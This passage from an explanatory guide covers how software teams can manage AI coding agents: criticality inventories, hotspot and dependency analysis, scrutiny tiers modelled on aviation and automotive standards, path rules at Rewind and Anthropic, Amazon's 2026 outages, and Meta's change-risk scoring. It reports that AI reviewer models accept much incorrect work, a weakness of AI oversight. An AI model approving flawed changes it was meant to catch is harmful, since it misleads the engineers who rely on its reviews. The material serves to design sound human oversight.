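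We can't conclude from the 81% that AI-written code is more dangerous, because the survey gives no comparable figure for human-written code. Suppose AI tools write 42% of a company's code, as the JetBrains survey suggests, and this code causes incidents as often as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. Large companies with complicated systems may well have three incidents in that time. The leaders also had to judge for themselves whether an incident was linked to AI.

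The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 79% of them said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. These are managers' impressions, but they fit Chen and Stratton's evidence that review had become the bottleneck in firms that adopted agents.

### Stronger models on large, old and concurrent code

For strong agents, branching and nesting now look like weak predictors of failure on tasks with good tests. The two controlled comparisons of clean and messy code found no significant gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6, and newer models are considerably stronger. However, the comparisons provide little evidence about the very worst files, and most tests of the newer models have not varied code complexity. Whether anyone can check the result appears to matter more than branching and nesting.

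The strongest models rarely fail on new code that comes with a clear specification. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build whole projects from scratch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually passed every hidden test. This result does not carry over to old systems, where agents can break rules that people have forgotten.

Agents have also converted very large amounts of old code when their output could be checked against a reliable reference. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes converting the core of GAMESS, a chemistry program, from the 1977 version of the Fortran language to the 2008 version. Under human supervision, agents converted almost all of its 56,448 lines, and every file reproduced the published test outputs to the last printed digit. The study concludes that this check, more than the agents' ability, determined how much work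 the researchers could safely delegate. According to *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), up to 64 Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into another programming language in 11 days. The result passed all the existing tests and went into production.

Both projects had an unusual advantage: the new code was supposed to do exactly what the old code did, so the old output could be used to check it. When the shop changes its refund rules, the old output is no longer the right answer, and someone has to work out which parts of it should stay the same. The same paper on Bun gives a first-hand account of a harder task, in which an agent removed a basic assumption from 189 files of a 717,000-line codebase. There were no tests to define the correct result, and no human reviewed the code. This single project shows that an agent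 can make a change of this size, but without an independent check it is weak evidence that the result is correct.

Tests help least with concurrent code, in which several operations run at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on bugs in operating system kernels, explains that a wrong fix in such code can freeze the system or silently corrupt data without failing a test. It attributes the slow progress of automated kernel repair more to a lack of ways to check fixes and to rules that must hold under concurrency than to an inability to write the code. The misplaced lock in the gift-card example is a small case of the same problem.

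Asking the agent to write a better test may not solve this. *ConCovUp* (2026) found that general coding agents were weak at writing tests for concurrent code unless they had tools that trace which parts of a program share data. The relevant operations are often spread over many files, so the agent has only a partial view of them when it writes the test, as it does when it edits the code.

Review by a second model is not a dependable substitute for a test either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often models acting as reviewers accepted correct and incorrect work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of the correct work but also 77% of the incorrect work. Claude Fable 5 accepted 99% and 93%. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it accepted correct and incorrect work at almost the same rate, 42% and 40%. These rates apply to the benchmark's cases, and ordinary changes may be easier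 to judge. Still, before a team lets one agent approve another's edits to its payment code, it would need to measure how many known faults the reviewer catches.

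## Finding the code that needs protection

Before giving agents access to a repository, a team needs an inventory of the code that deserves extra care. It can build one in five steps:

1. List the jobs the software does whose failure would be unacceptable, and trace each job to the files that carry it out.
2. Measure how complex each file is and how often it changes.
3. Count how many other files depend on it.
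4. Add its incident history, its test coverage and whether anyone still understands it.
5. Have the engineers responsible for the code correct the result.

Scripts can collect most of the measurements. Only people who know the business can say which failures are unacceptable, so that list comes first.

### From unacceptable failures to files

*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts from the premise that an organization can't protect everything equally. Its method works down from the organization's goals to the activities that serve them, the systems those activities rely on, and the components of those systems. It then works back up, tracing how a failure in each component would affect its system and the organization, which reveals dependencies that are easy to miss on the way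 down. The report covers whole systems, including hardware, but a software team can apply the same method to files.

For the online shop, the list of unacceptable failures might include charging the wrong amount, letting someone into another customer's account and losing order records. To trace the first of these, an engineer starts at the "buy" button and follows the calls through the basket, the discount rules and the tax calculator to the card charge, noting every file. Recording which functions run during a test purchase will catch some files the engineer missed, but only for that kind of purchase, since buying with a voucher runs other code. The engineer then works back through the files and checks what else would fail if each one did. The tax calculator may also supply the figures for the shop's tax return, in which case a fault there could make the return wrong, a failure that nobody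 had put on the list.

### Hotspot analysis

Hotspot analysis ranks files by combining their complexity with how often developers change them. CodeScene's product documentation, *Hotspots*, uses lines of code to approximate complexity and the number of changes to approximate effort. Any team can get both from its repository. The reasoning is that a complex file causes little trouble while nobody touches it, but frequent trouble if people edit it often.

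In one example from CodeScene, the main hotspots make up 5.5% of the code but account for 23% of the bugs and 17.6% of the development effort. They have about five times as many bugs as the rest of the code relative to their size, but only about 1.4 times as many relative to the work done on them. Most of the difference in bugs is therefore associated with how much the code is edited. Hotspots are still a reasonable guide to where the next faulty edit will happen, because edits are concentrated there.

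Hotspot lists are a poor guide to how much harm an edit will do. CodeScene gives unhealthy code a lower priority if it is stable, which makes sense when a team is deciding what to clean up, but not when it is deciding what to protect. An administrator check, for example, might go five years without an edit and come near the bottom of every hotspot list. By then, people may also have forgotten how it works.

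Agents make the number of changes harder to interpret. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how GitHub projects adopted coding agents, notes that agents delete a lot of code as well as adding it. Researchers have traditionally associated such churn with defects, but the study suggests it may not always be a problem, because agents make it easy to write exploratory code and throw it away. A team can count agents' changes separately so that a week of experiments doesn't push a harmless file to the top of the list.

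### Counting dependents

A dependency graph has an arrow from each file to every file it uses. Files with an arrow straight to the logging helper are its direct dependents, and files that reach it only through other files are its indirect dependents. A fault in the helper can affect both. Managers often know little about these links, so Zimmermann and Nagappan proposed using the graph to find central code that is more likely to have defects, in *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs*.

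The number of modules an edit can affect often varies widely within a project. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, measured how far an edit to a single module (a directory of files) could reach in five open-source projects. In FastAPI, a framework for building web services, an edit to a typical module can affect only that module, but an edit to the main package can affect 177 of the 195 modules. In Axum, a similar framework, an edit to a typical module also affects only that module, but edits to about one in ten can affect at least 91% of the project. *BTAE* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own code, where one core file reaches 268 other items and a file at the edge reaches 14. Its policy concentrates mandatory human review on the files with the longest reach. A team with few reviewers can do the same, although the result depends on the size of the units it counts. In Gin, which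 has only seven modules, the median edit reached 57% of them. Large directories inflate the figure because an edit to one file counts as an edit to the whole directory.

Dependency counts can also be too low. Tools that read import statements miss files that a program chooses by name while it runs, and may miss code that another tool generates. Tiwari and colleagues list both as weaknesses of their own tool. If the shop's settings file names the payment module to load, that module will appear to have no dependents. These tools also miss links through a shared database. The change history can reveal some of the missing links, because files that developers repeatedly change together often depend on each other even if neither refers to the other. A plain count also gives every dependent the same weight, so code that draws a chart counts as much as code that charges a card.

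A script, rather than an agent, should list the code that depends on a package, because an agent may leave some out and a person reading the list can't easily see what is missing. In *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026), the agent Cursor received a map of a codebase and had to identify the services and bundles that would be affected if a core package failed to build. It named only some of the direct dependents, although it had found the full set without the map. The map turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only four of the study's 240 questions.

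### The leaf-node rule

Dependency counts can also show where an agent might work with little supervision. Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, gave a 2025 talk, *Vibe coding in prod*, about letting an AI write production code without reading the result. He recommended doing this in leaf nodes, the features at the edge of a system that nothing else depends on, while engineers continue to understand the core in depth.

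His reason was technical debt, the extra work that badly designed code causes later. People can often test whether a program works without reading its code, but Schluntz knew of no good way to measure technical debt without reading it. The debt matters less in a leaf node, because nobody is likely to build on the code or need to change it.

His example was a 22,000-line change, written largely by Claude, to the production code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models with rewards. People spent days defining the requirements and guiding Claude. Most of the change was in leaf nodes, and people reviewed the parts that would need to be extended later. For the rest, they ran long stress tests and designed the system so a person could easily check its inputs and outputs. Schluntz said the team became as confident in this change as in any other and saved about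 a week of work. He gave no figures for faults found afterward.

The rule shows where bad design will do the least damage, but a fault there can still do serious damage. Suppose the shop has a nightly job that pays its suppliers. No other code uses it, so it is a leaf node, but a fault could send every payment twice. When an audience member asked Schluntz how to keep leaf nodes secure, he replied that people need to know enough to recognize what is dangerous, and that the code in his example ran entirely offline. We can therefore learn little from his example about leaf nodes that are open to the internet. Schluntz also hoped that someone would build frameworks with the login and payment parts already written, so that people could safely vibe code the user interface.

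A leaf node stops being one if another feature starts to use it, and the technical debt in its unread code then becomes part of the core. A team that adopts the rule should watch for new dependents and exclude any leaf node that moves money, controls access or writes to shared data. Schluntz expected people to trust AI with code closer to the core as models improved, but a duplicate supplier payment would cost just as much even if better models made it less likely.

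### Incidents, tests and people who understand the code

For each past incident, the team can note which files the repair changed and look for files that appear repeatedly. Gopalsamy (2026), in *When AI Writes More Code, Safety Becomes the Bottleneck*, treats a cluster of bugs and incidents in one area as a reason to improve the code there, and it is an equally good reason to protect that code. A lack of past incidents is weaker evidence that code doesn't need protection. Some code has no incidents only because it rarely runs, and flaws can go unnoticed. Debian's faulty OpenSSL package was in use for well over a year before the flaw was announced.

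Test coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that links each test to the functions it tests and lists the relevant tests for each file. The tool is meant to help agents choose which tests to run, but a team could use the same list to find critical files with no tests. High coverage is less informative than a lack of tests, because tests can run every line of the refund code without checking what happens on the second click.

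To find out whether anyone understands a file, the team can ask who could explain why it works the way it does. Another sign of trouble, Gopalsamy suggests, is that new engineers struggle to predict what the code will do. Being listed as a file's owner doesn't prove that someone understands it. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, studied popular GitHub projects that use a CODEOWNERS file, which names the people responsible for particular files. They found that 79% of the named owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors, though some of them may know the code well from reviewing it.

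Next, the responsible engineers go through the draft file by file. The NIST method also has the program manager or a group set the final levels after a joint review, because the people who analyzed each part know different things. An engineer may know that a directory with a high score contains code the company switched off last year, or that a harmless-looking script sends its output to the bank. The team should write down the reason for each correction, or the next person to run the scripts will undo it.

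### An example with three files

Suppose the inventory includes the three files below. The numbers are invented. Complexity means cyclomatic complexity, and multiplying it by the number of changes gives a simple hotspot score.

| File | Complexity | Changes per year | Complexity × changes | Direct dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 40 |
| Report exporter | 60 | 2 | 120 | 0 |
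| Logging helper | 3 | 4 | 12 | 200, including payments |

Ranking by complexity alone puts the report exporter first and the logging helper last. The hotspot score puts the tax calculator first but still leaves the logging helper last. Ranking by dependents puts the logging helper first and the exporter last.

The tax calculator deserves the most protection. Its code is complex, and each of the 30 changes made to it every year could introduce a fault that charges customers the wrong amount.

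The logging helper also needs protection, even though it is simple. The payment code calls it, so if an edit makes it crash when the disk is full, the shop may be unable to take payments. Another edit might make it record everything it receives, including card numbers, in a file that many employees can read. Checking every edit carefully would take little time, because the file is short and changes only four times a year.

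Agents can work on the exporter under the ordinary rules. If it breaks, someone gets a bad report, and the shop can fix the code and run it again. This would change if an engineer pointed out that the shop uses the exported totals for its tax return. A wrong total could then go unnoticed until an audit, a risk that the table would not have shown.

Tiwari and colleagues combine changes and dependents in a single risk score:

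*r* = ½ min(1, *c*/20) + ½ min(1, *d*/10)

*c* is the number of commits in the past 90 days and *d* is the number of direct dependents. The formula was presented for scoring directories, but it also works for files. If the changes are spread evenly over the year, the tax calculator scores 0.68, the logging helper 0.52 and the exporter 0.01. This order is sensible, but the formula doesn't account for how much harm a failure would cause. The administrator check, with one dependent and no recent changes, would score only 0.05, so the team would protect it only because they began with a list of unacceptable failures.

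### How the map goes wrong

The finished inventory starts to go out of date with the next merge. *Assay* offers a partial solution. When a check such as a test run passes, the tool stores a digital fingerprint of the code it covered and everything that code depends on. If any of that code changes, the check no longer counts. A team could store its ratings in the same way, but the fingerprints would need to include dependencies as well as the rated code. When Tiwari and colleagues simulated edits to four random modules at a time, fingerprinting only the checked code missed between 23% and 68% of the checks that needed repeating across the five projects.

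A file's rating can also go out of date when other code starts using the file. When the payment code first calls the logging helper, the helper becomes critical even though nobody edited it. Recounting dependents after every merge would catch this and takes very little time. The *Assay* tool indexed all 1,142 files of FastAPI from scratch in about half a second.

Some files have no owner, often because the team that wrote them no longer exists. Nobody corrects these files' ratings, and quite possibly nobody understands the code. Protecting such a file until someone takes responsibility for it is safer than assuming it doesn't matter.

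Shared helpers are easy to overlook because they don't belong to any one business function. Configuration is even easier to miss, since it has no complexity score and may not appear in the dependency graph. A wrong tax rate in a settings file does the same harm as a fault in the tax calculator, and an edit to the build workflow could switch off the tests that protect both. Some projects assign owners to these files. Lulla and colleagues found that folders for GitHub settings and workflows were among the most common targets of the more specific ownership rules.

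Teams can also mark so much code as critical that the label no longer helps identify risky changes. Of the 645 repositories with a valid CODEOWNERS file, 430 assigned owners to at least 90% of their files, and 244 had a single rule covering every file. In the high-coverage projects that Lulla and colleagues examined more closely, 93% of pull requests changed a file with an owner, compared with 11% in projects that covered no more than a tenth of their files. A blanket rule may be convenient for assigning reviewers, but reviewers can't use it to identify the changes that need extra care. Teams can keep the critical list short by requiring every entry to include a description of the unacceptable failure that the file could cause.

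Even an accurate list may not change what people do. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports that deploying a bug-prediction algorithm across Google led to no identifiable change in developers' behavior. People can easily ignore a warning that requires no action, so each label needs specific requirements for any person or agent that edits the file.

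## Setting levels of scrutiny for each part of the codebase

A scrutiny tier is a class of code or changes with a fixed set of requirements for review, testing and release. The simplest way to assign tiers is by location. The team gives every file or system a tier in advance, and any change to it must meet that tier's requirements, regardless of the change's size or author. A script can apply this rule using only the list of changed files, and programmers know before they start which requirements a change will have to meet.

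### A four-tier example

The online shop could sort its inventory like this:

| Tier | Examples | Who may start a change | Who approves it | Required tests | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Password and encryption code, the administrator check, the list of tiers | An engineer. Agents may read the code but not edit it | Two code owners | All existing tests, plus tests of every invariant, written by someone other than the author | 1% of users for a day while an engineer watches, then everyone |
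| Guarded | Refund calculation, tax calculator, logging helper | An engineer, or an agent on a task that an engineer assigned | One code owner | All existing tests, plus a test of each invariant the change could break | 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone |
| Standard | Product search, report exporter | Any engineer or agent | Any engineer who did not write or assign the change | All existing tests, plus a test of the new behavior | Everyone at once, with an engineer ready to revert |
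| Open | Dashboard greeting, floor-map labels | Any engineer or agent | Nobody, if the automated checks pass | All existing tests | Automatic, with an automatic revert if errors rise |

Agents can read Locked code because they need to know what it does. An agent that couldn't see the administrator check might write a second one with slightly different rules. Read access also lets an agent report a fault in Locked code and leave the repair to an engineer.

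The refund calculation is in a less strict tier than the administrator check, even though the earlier estimate gave edits to it a higher expected cost. A wrong refund soon shows up in the accounts, so a small first release limits the loss. A weak encryption key can go unnoticed for years, as Debian's did, and reverting the code does not repair keys already in use. The refund code also changes often, so banning agents from it would create more work for the shop's developers.

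A change that touches several tiers has to meet the requirements of the strictest one. This particularly affects agents, whose changes are more likely to touch multiple files. Suppose 5% of the shop's files are Locked or Guarded. A change to one randomly chosen file has a 5% chance of needing a code owner, but for a change to ten files the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure would probably be lower, since related files tend to change together. An engineer can split a change so that the harmless part doesn't have to wait, provided each part works without the other.

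Code can also move out of its tier. If an agent moves the tax rules into a new file, a code owner reviews that change because it touches the old file, but may not review the next edit to the new file. A script can reduce this risk by giving each new file the tier of its folder and alerting a code owner when a change moves code out of a Locked or Guarded file.

### Safety levels for aircraft and cars

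Aircraft makers have assigned levels to software for decades. Their current standard, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, has five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a number of objectives that developers must meet. Some of these require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage the tests must reach | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
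|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision and MC/DC | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Statement and decision | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | Statement | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, with some inconvenience or extra work for the crew | None | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 |

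Statement coverage means the tests run every statement. Decision coverage means they also make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

For example, suppose the shop gives a refund if a customer has paid and the purchase is either recent or faulty. Two tests are enough for decision coverage, such as a paid purchase that is both recent and faulty, and an unpaid one. Both would still pass if a programmer had written "recent and faulty" by mistake. MC/DC needs at least four tests here:

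| Paid | Recent | Faulty | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

The first and second rows differ only in whether the purchase is recent, the first and third only in whether it is faulty, and the second and fourth only in whether the customer has paid. If the code had the mistaken "and", the second and third tests would fail. MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* independent conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ.

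MC/DC does not require testing combinations across separate decisions, so it could miss the double refund, which appears only when a customer pays in instalments and then clicks twice. DO-178C also requires developers to write down the software's requirements and test each one, which is a second safeguard against this kind of fault. If the shop had written down that it must never refund more than the customer paid, its developers would have had to test that requirement.

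The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D (the strictest). Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S, up to 3), how often drivers are in a situation where it could cause harm (E, up to 4) and how hard it is for them to control (C, up to 3). The standard combines the ratings using a lookup table, which gives the same result as adding them when all three are at least 1. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

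A brake failure scores 3 for severity if it could kill people, 4 for exposure if it matters on most trips, and 3 for controllability if most drivers couldn't avoid a crash. The total is 10, which makes it ASIL D. If the same failure mattered only in a situation that makes up less than 1% of driving time, the exposure score would be 2 and the level would drop to ASIL B. ISO 26262 highly recommends branch coverage, which is close to decision coverage, for ASIL B and above, and MC/DC for ASIL D.

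### What carries over to ordinary software

Both standards set the level of code by the harm it could cause, not by its complexity. Even a single comparison is level A if it can bring down an aircraft. Ordinary software teams can also use potential harm to set the minimum tier, then take extra care with complex code within that tier.

Both standards also cover simple code that shares a computer with critical code. If the less critical code could interfere with the critical code, for example by overwriting its memory, developers have to isolate the less critical code or hold it to the higher level. The shop's logging helper is in the Guarded tier for the same reason. The helper could move down to Standard if the shop ran it as a separate program that never received card numbers and could crash without stopping payments.

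Having someone other than the author write the tests is also useful, especially when the author is an agent, which can put the same mistake into the code and its tests. The shop does this for Locked code.

Much of the rest would be too expensive for an online shop. Meeting 71 objectives makes sense for a flight control system that rarely changes, but not for a website that changes every day. Aircraft makers also have to find nearly all the dangerous faults before release, because they can't try new software on 1% of flights first. A shop can try a change on 1% of its visitors, so it can put some of its effort into small releases and fast reverts. It also has to define its own harms, because the safety standards focus on injury and death and barely cover problems like a double charge or a leaked address.

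DO-178C and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 have no separate level for AI-written code, and they require the same checks whoever or whatever wrote it. If a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C also requires developers to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the job. An agent that writes code wouldn't need to be qualified if the code then went through every required check, but an agent that replaced the reviewer would. Teams that don't have to follow these standards could apply the same principle by asking for more evidence that an agent is dependable if it approves changes than if it only writes them.

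*Developments in Accountable AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, recommends senior review specifically for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customer experience. A team might adopt such a rule because agents produce changes quickly, and the person who submits one may not understand it as well as someone who wrote it by hand.

Requiring stricter review for AI-assisted changes only works if reviewers know which changes involved AI, and an agent's changes may not be labeled. Engineers might also stop reporting their use of AI if doing so meant a longer wait. A rule based on the part of the codebase being changed avoids both problems and also covers human mistakes. For critical code, it is the better starting point, and a team can add requirements for agents where it has evidence that their changes fail more often.

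### Path rules at Rewind and Anthropic

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes how Rewind, a company that backs up other businesses' data, lets an AI reviewer approve some changes by itself but requires a person to review changes to listed paths (file and folder locations). The list covers login, access permissions, secrets such as passwords, encryption, infrastructure and any file that affects who can approve future changes. An ordinary program enforces this requirement, whatever the AI reviewer concludes. Only code owners can approve changes to the file containing the list, because otherwise someone could remove a path and then edit the code there without human review.

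Rewind decided that one template would not suit all of its more than 400 repositories, because code that is harmless in an automatically generated library may be dangerous in a service that handles customers' credentials. An AI model searched each repository and proposed paths to protect. People then reviewed the proposals one repository at a time, removing paths that didn't fit and adding those the model had missed. Looking for missing paths is the most important step, because unlisted paths get no protection from this rule.

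The path rules apply to everyone's changes, with one extra condition for agents. The AI reviewer may approve a change that an agent wrote, but a person has to merge it. That person is then accountable for the change, although they could merge it without reading the code.

In the first week, the verdicts of Rewind's AI reviewer did not affect merging. Rewind required them to agree with human reviewers at least 90% of the time before letting them count. After another week, this time in live use, the AI was approving about 40% of pull requests, and people who also reviewed those changes agreed with it about 99% of the time. Many of the approved changes were routine one-line updates to a new version of an internal library.

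North reports no reverts or incidents linked to the approved changes and calls the numbers directional. At about 40 merges a day, two weeks would produce roughly 200 approvals, and zero failures in 200 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Some faults also take longer than two weeks to appear. The results support continuing the trial, but they can't show that the remaining paths are safe to leave to the AI reviewer.

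Anthropic's Claude Code team divides its own code in a similar way. Team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described the process in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). An automated reviewer checks every pull request. For the most critical changes to the core of the product, such as changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), a code owner also reviews the code by hand. For changes to the outer layers, the automated reviewer increasingly does the whole review.

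The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed every change. When the automated reviewer appeared to catch every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of test cases and checks that later versions of the reviewer catch the fault.

This approach is more cautious than Rewind's, because a file keeps its human review until there is evidence that it doesn't need it. But the automated reviewer's record of catching every issue covers only the issues that people or incidents revealed, so it stays perfect if both reviewers miss a violation of an unwritten rule and no incident exposes it. Wu and Shihipar gave no revert or incident rates for the outer layers, so other teams can copy the method but can't tell from the interview how well it works.

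### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon reportedly introduced temporary controls on its most important retail systems after a series of outages in early March 2026. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and said Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible.

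A much larger outage followed on March 5. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and account information. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed a software deployment. The internal documents reportedly put the loss at 6.3 million orders and traced it to a change released without the formal documentation and approval process.

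The two outages were among four high-severity incidents in one week, the *Financial Times* reported. Amazon's retail technology leaders discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting on March 10. An internal document for the meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

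Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of technology for Amazon's retail site, told staff that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping experience. The controls were to last 90 days and cover about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. According to NDTV, two people had to review each change, engineers had to record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system checked it against Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using AI agents and others using fixed rules.

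The *Financial Times* reported a further requirement, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this in a public statement, saying it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a wider impact than it should have. Its cloud division, AWS, had a separate incident involving the coding agent Kiro but was not involved in the retail outages.

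Amazon's denial doesn't conflict with the reported Tier-1 controls. It rejects approval rules for AI users and doesn't mention those controls, which depended on the system and applied to everyone's changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the controls and the denial. The accounts do conflict over senior sign-off and over how much AI contributed to the outages, and the public evidence doesn't settle either dispute. Amazon has an interest in defending the tools it sells and asks its engineers to use, but it also knows more about the causes than outsiders do.

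If the reported numbers are right, the March 5 outage led to about 50 times as many lost orders as the one on March 2, and its reported cause was a skipped approval process. A rule that applied only to AI-assisted changes might not have covered the change involved. A stricter tier might not have prevented the outage either, since someone was able to release the change without going through the existing process. Tiers only help if the release system blocks changes that have not met the requirements.

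The 90-day period that began in mid-March ended in mid-June, and it is unclear whether Amazon then dropped the controls, extended them or made some of them permanent. In June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported the view of Amazon's top security engineer that human approval of AI decisions breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent. This suggests that Amazon would not have wanted to require a second reviewer for every Tier-1 change permanently.

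In an October memo to Amazon's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) advises teams to judge their work by long-term outcomes. The memo calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes deeply flawed and warns that treating them as targets could increase costs and complexity, but it also says they have so far correlated well with the results that matter. None of this shows whether the 90-day controls reduced outages.

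### Harmless edits in critical files, dangerous edits elsewhere

A rule based on location treats every edit to a file the same. In the refund code, a spelling correction in an error message waits for a code owner just as a new refund rule would. If 40 of the file's 50 edits a year are this harmless and each waits a day, that adds up to 40 days of delay for almost no benefit. The owner also gets used to approving edits without finding anything wrong, and may be less careful when a dangerous one arrives.

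DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from Google's research program on software delivery, suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval, broken down by risk. If harmless edits wait as long as dangerous ones, the team could allow narrow exceptions that a script can verify. For example, a script can confirm that an edit changes only comments by comparing the rest of the program before and after the edit. Even this exception carries some risk, because a wrong comment can mislead the next agent that reads it.

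Dangerous edits outside the critical files are harder to deal with. If a programmer removes the sort from the function that loads a customer's orders, the monthly statements break even though the statement code hasn't changed. An agent could write a new page in the Standard tier that calls the refund function twice. The change would not include the refund file, so the file's owner would not see it. Path rules also can't cover documents outside the codebase, and the wiki in the Amazon case may not have been in any repository.

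A change's location can still help reviewers decide which changes to check most closely. Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes a month. Of the 100 that touch Locked or Guarded files, 5 are dangerous, and the other 900 include 5 more. The changes to Locked and Guarded files are then a tenth of the total but include half of the dangerous ones.

| Location | Changes | Dangerous changes | Share dangerous |
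|---|---|---|---|
| Locked or Guarded files | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Other files | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

The code owners review a tenth of the changes and see half of the dangerous ones. A change to the protected files is about nine times as likely to be dangerous as a change elsewhere. But the owners also review 95 safe changes, and the other 5 dangerous ones go through under the lighter rules. Extending the strict rules to every file would bring those 5 to the owners too, but they would have ten times as many changes to review.

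Finer tiers help only up to a point, because a safe edit and a dangerous one may belong in the same folder. North gives the example of a 12-line database migration that adds an index, a structure that speeds up searches, to a table with 50 million rows. The migration can lock the table and take the live system down, though the same 12 lines would normally be harmless on a table with a hundred rows. A path rule for the migration folder would hold up both edits, and without the rule both could go through.

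Someone has to look at the change itself to tell the two migrations apart. GitLab's *Security Change Management Procedure* sorts individual changes into three categories. A team can handle a minor change internally. A standard change, which is low-risk, fairly common and follows a set procedure, needs peer review, approval from a code owner or the managers of the affected teams, and a further review after it goes live. Comprehensive changes are high-risk, high-impact or more complex. These categories can separate a safe migration from a dangerous one, but only if whoever classifies the change recognizes the danger.

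Rewind combines both methods. A serious finding, such as a migration that could lock a table, raises a change's risk rating wherever the file is. A low rating can't remove the human review required for a listed path. The shop could likewise treat its tiers as minimums that a risk score can raise but never lower. This would catch some dangerous changes outside the protected files, but the spelling correction in the refund code would still have to wait for the owner.

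## Scoring the risk of each change

A team can estimate how likely each change is to cause an incident, rather than sorting files in advance, and send only the riskier changes to people. A spelling correction in the refund code could then merge without waiting for an owner, while a dangerous database migration would go to a person whatever folder it was in.

Meta used to stop nearly all merging around holidays and other busy periods, a practice called a code freeze. It later froze only changes that touched a list of paths chosen by experts, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). The list reflected the experts' impressions of risk, needed constant updating by hand and held up harmless edits, such as changes to comments. Meta then began to score each change for risk instead. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), this let engineers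 merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked during one sensitive period in 2024, with minimal effect on the live system.

### The Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. An early version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each feature of a change a fixed weight. The features included the size of the change, the author's experience, the complexity of the files, past incidents in the same folder and whether the code belonged to a critical service. The formula did not use what the edit did, so it could flag an edit that only added a code comment because an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident.

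Later versions use a language model that reads the title, the test plan and the changed lines. Meta trained it on past changes, labeling each one 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. A new change's score is the probability the model gives to the label 1. This is not the real chance of an incident, because the training data had one harmful change for every five harmless ones, a far higher share than in practice. The score is still useful for ranking changes, so Meta sets its thresholds as percentiles.

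Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later changes, with 305 incidents. By flagging the riskiest 10% of changes, the best language model caught 42.3% of the incidents and the regression caught 27.9%. Language models without the special training did worse than the regression, so a team can't assume that a general-purpose model will rank its changes well.

### What a flag means

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, illustrate the score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. About two changes in a thousand cause an outage at Meta, according to Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*. In 10,000 changes, that makes 20 incidents:

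| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.09% |

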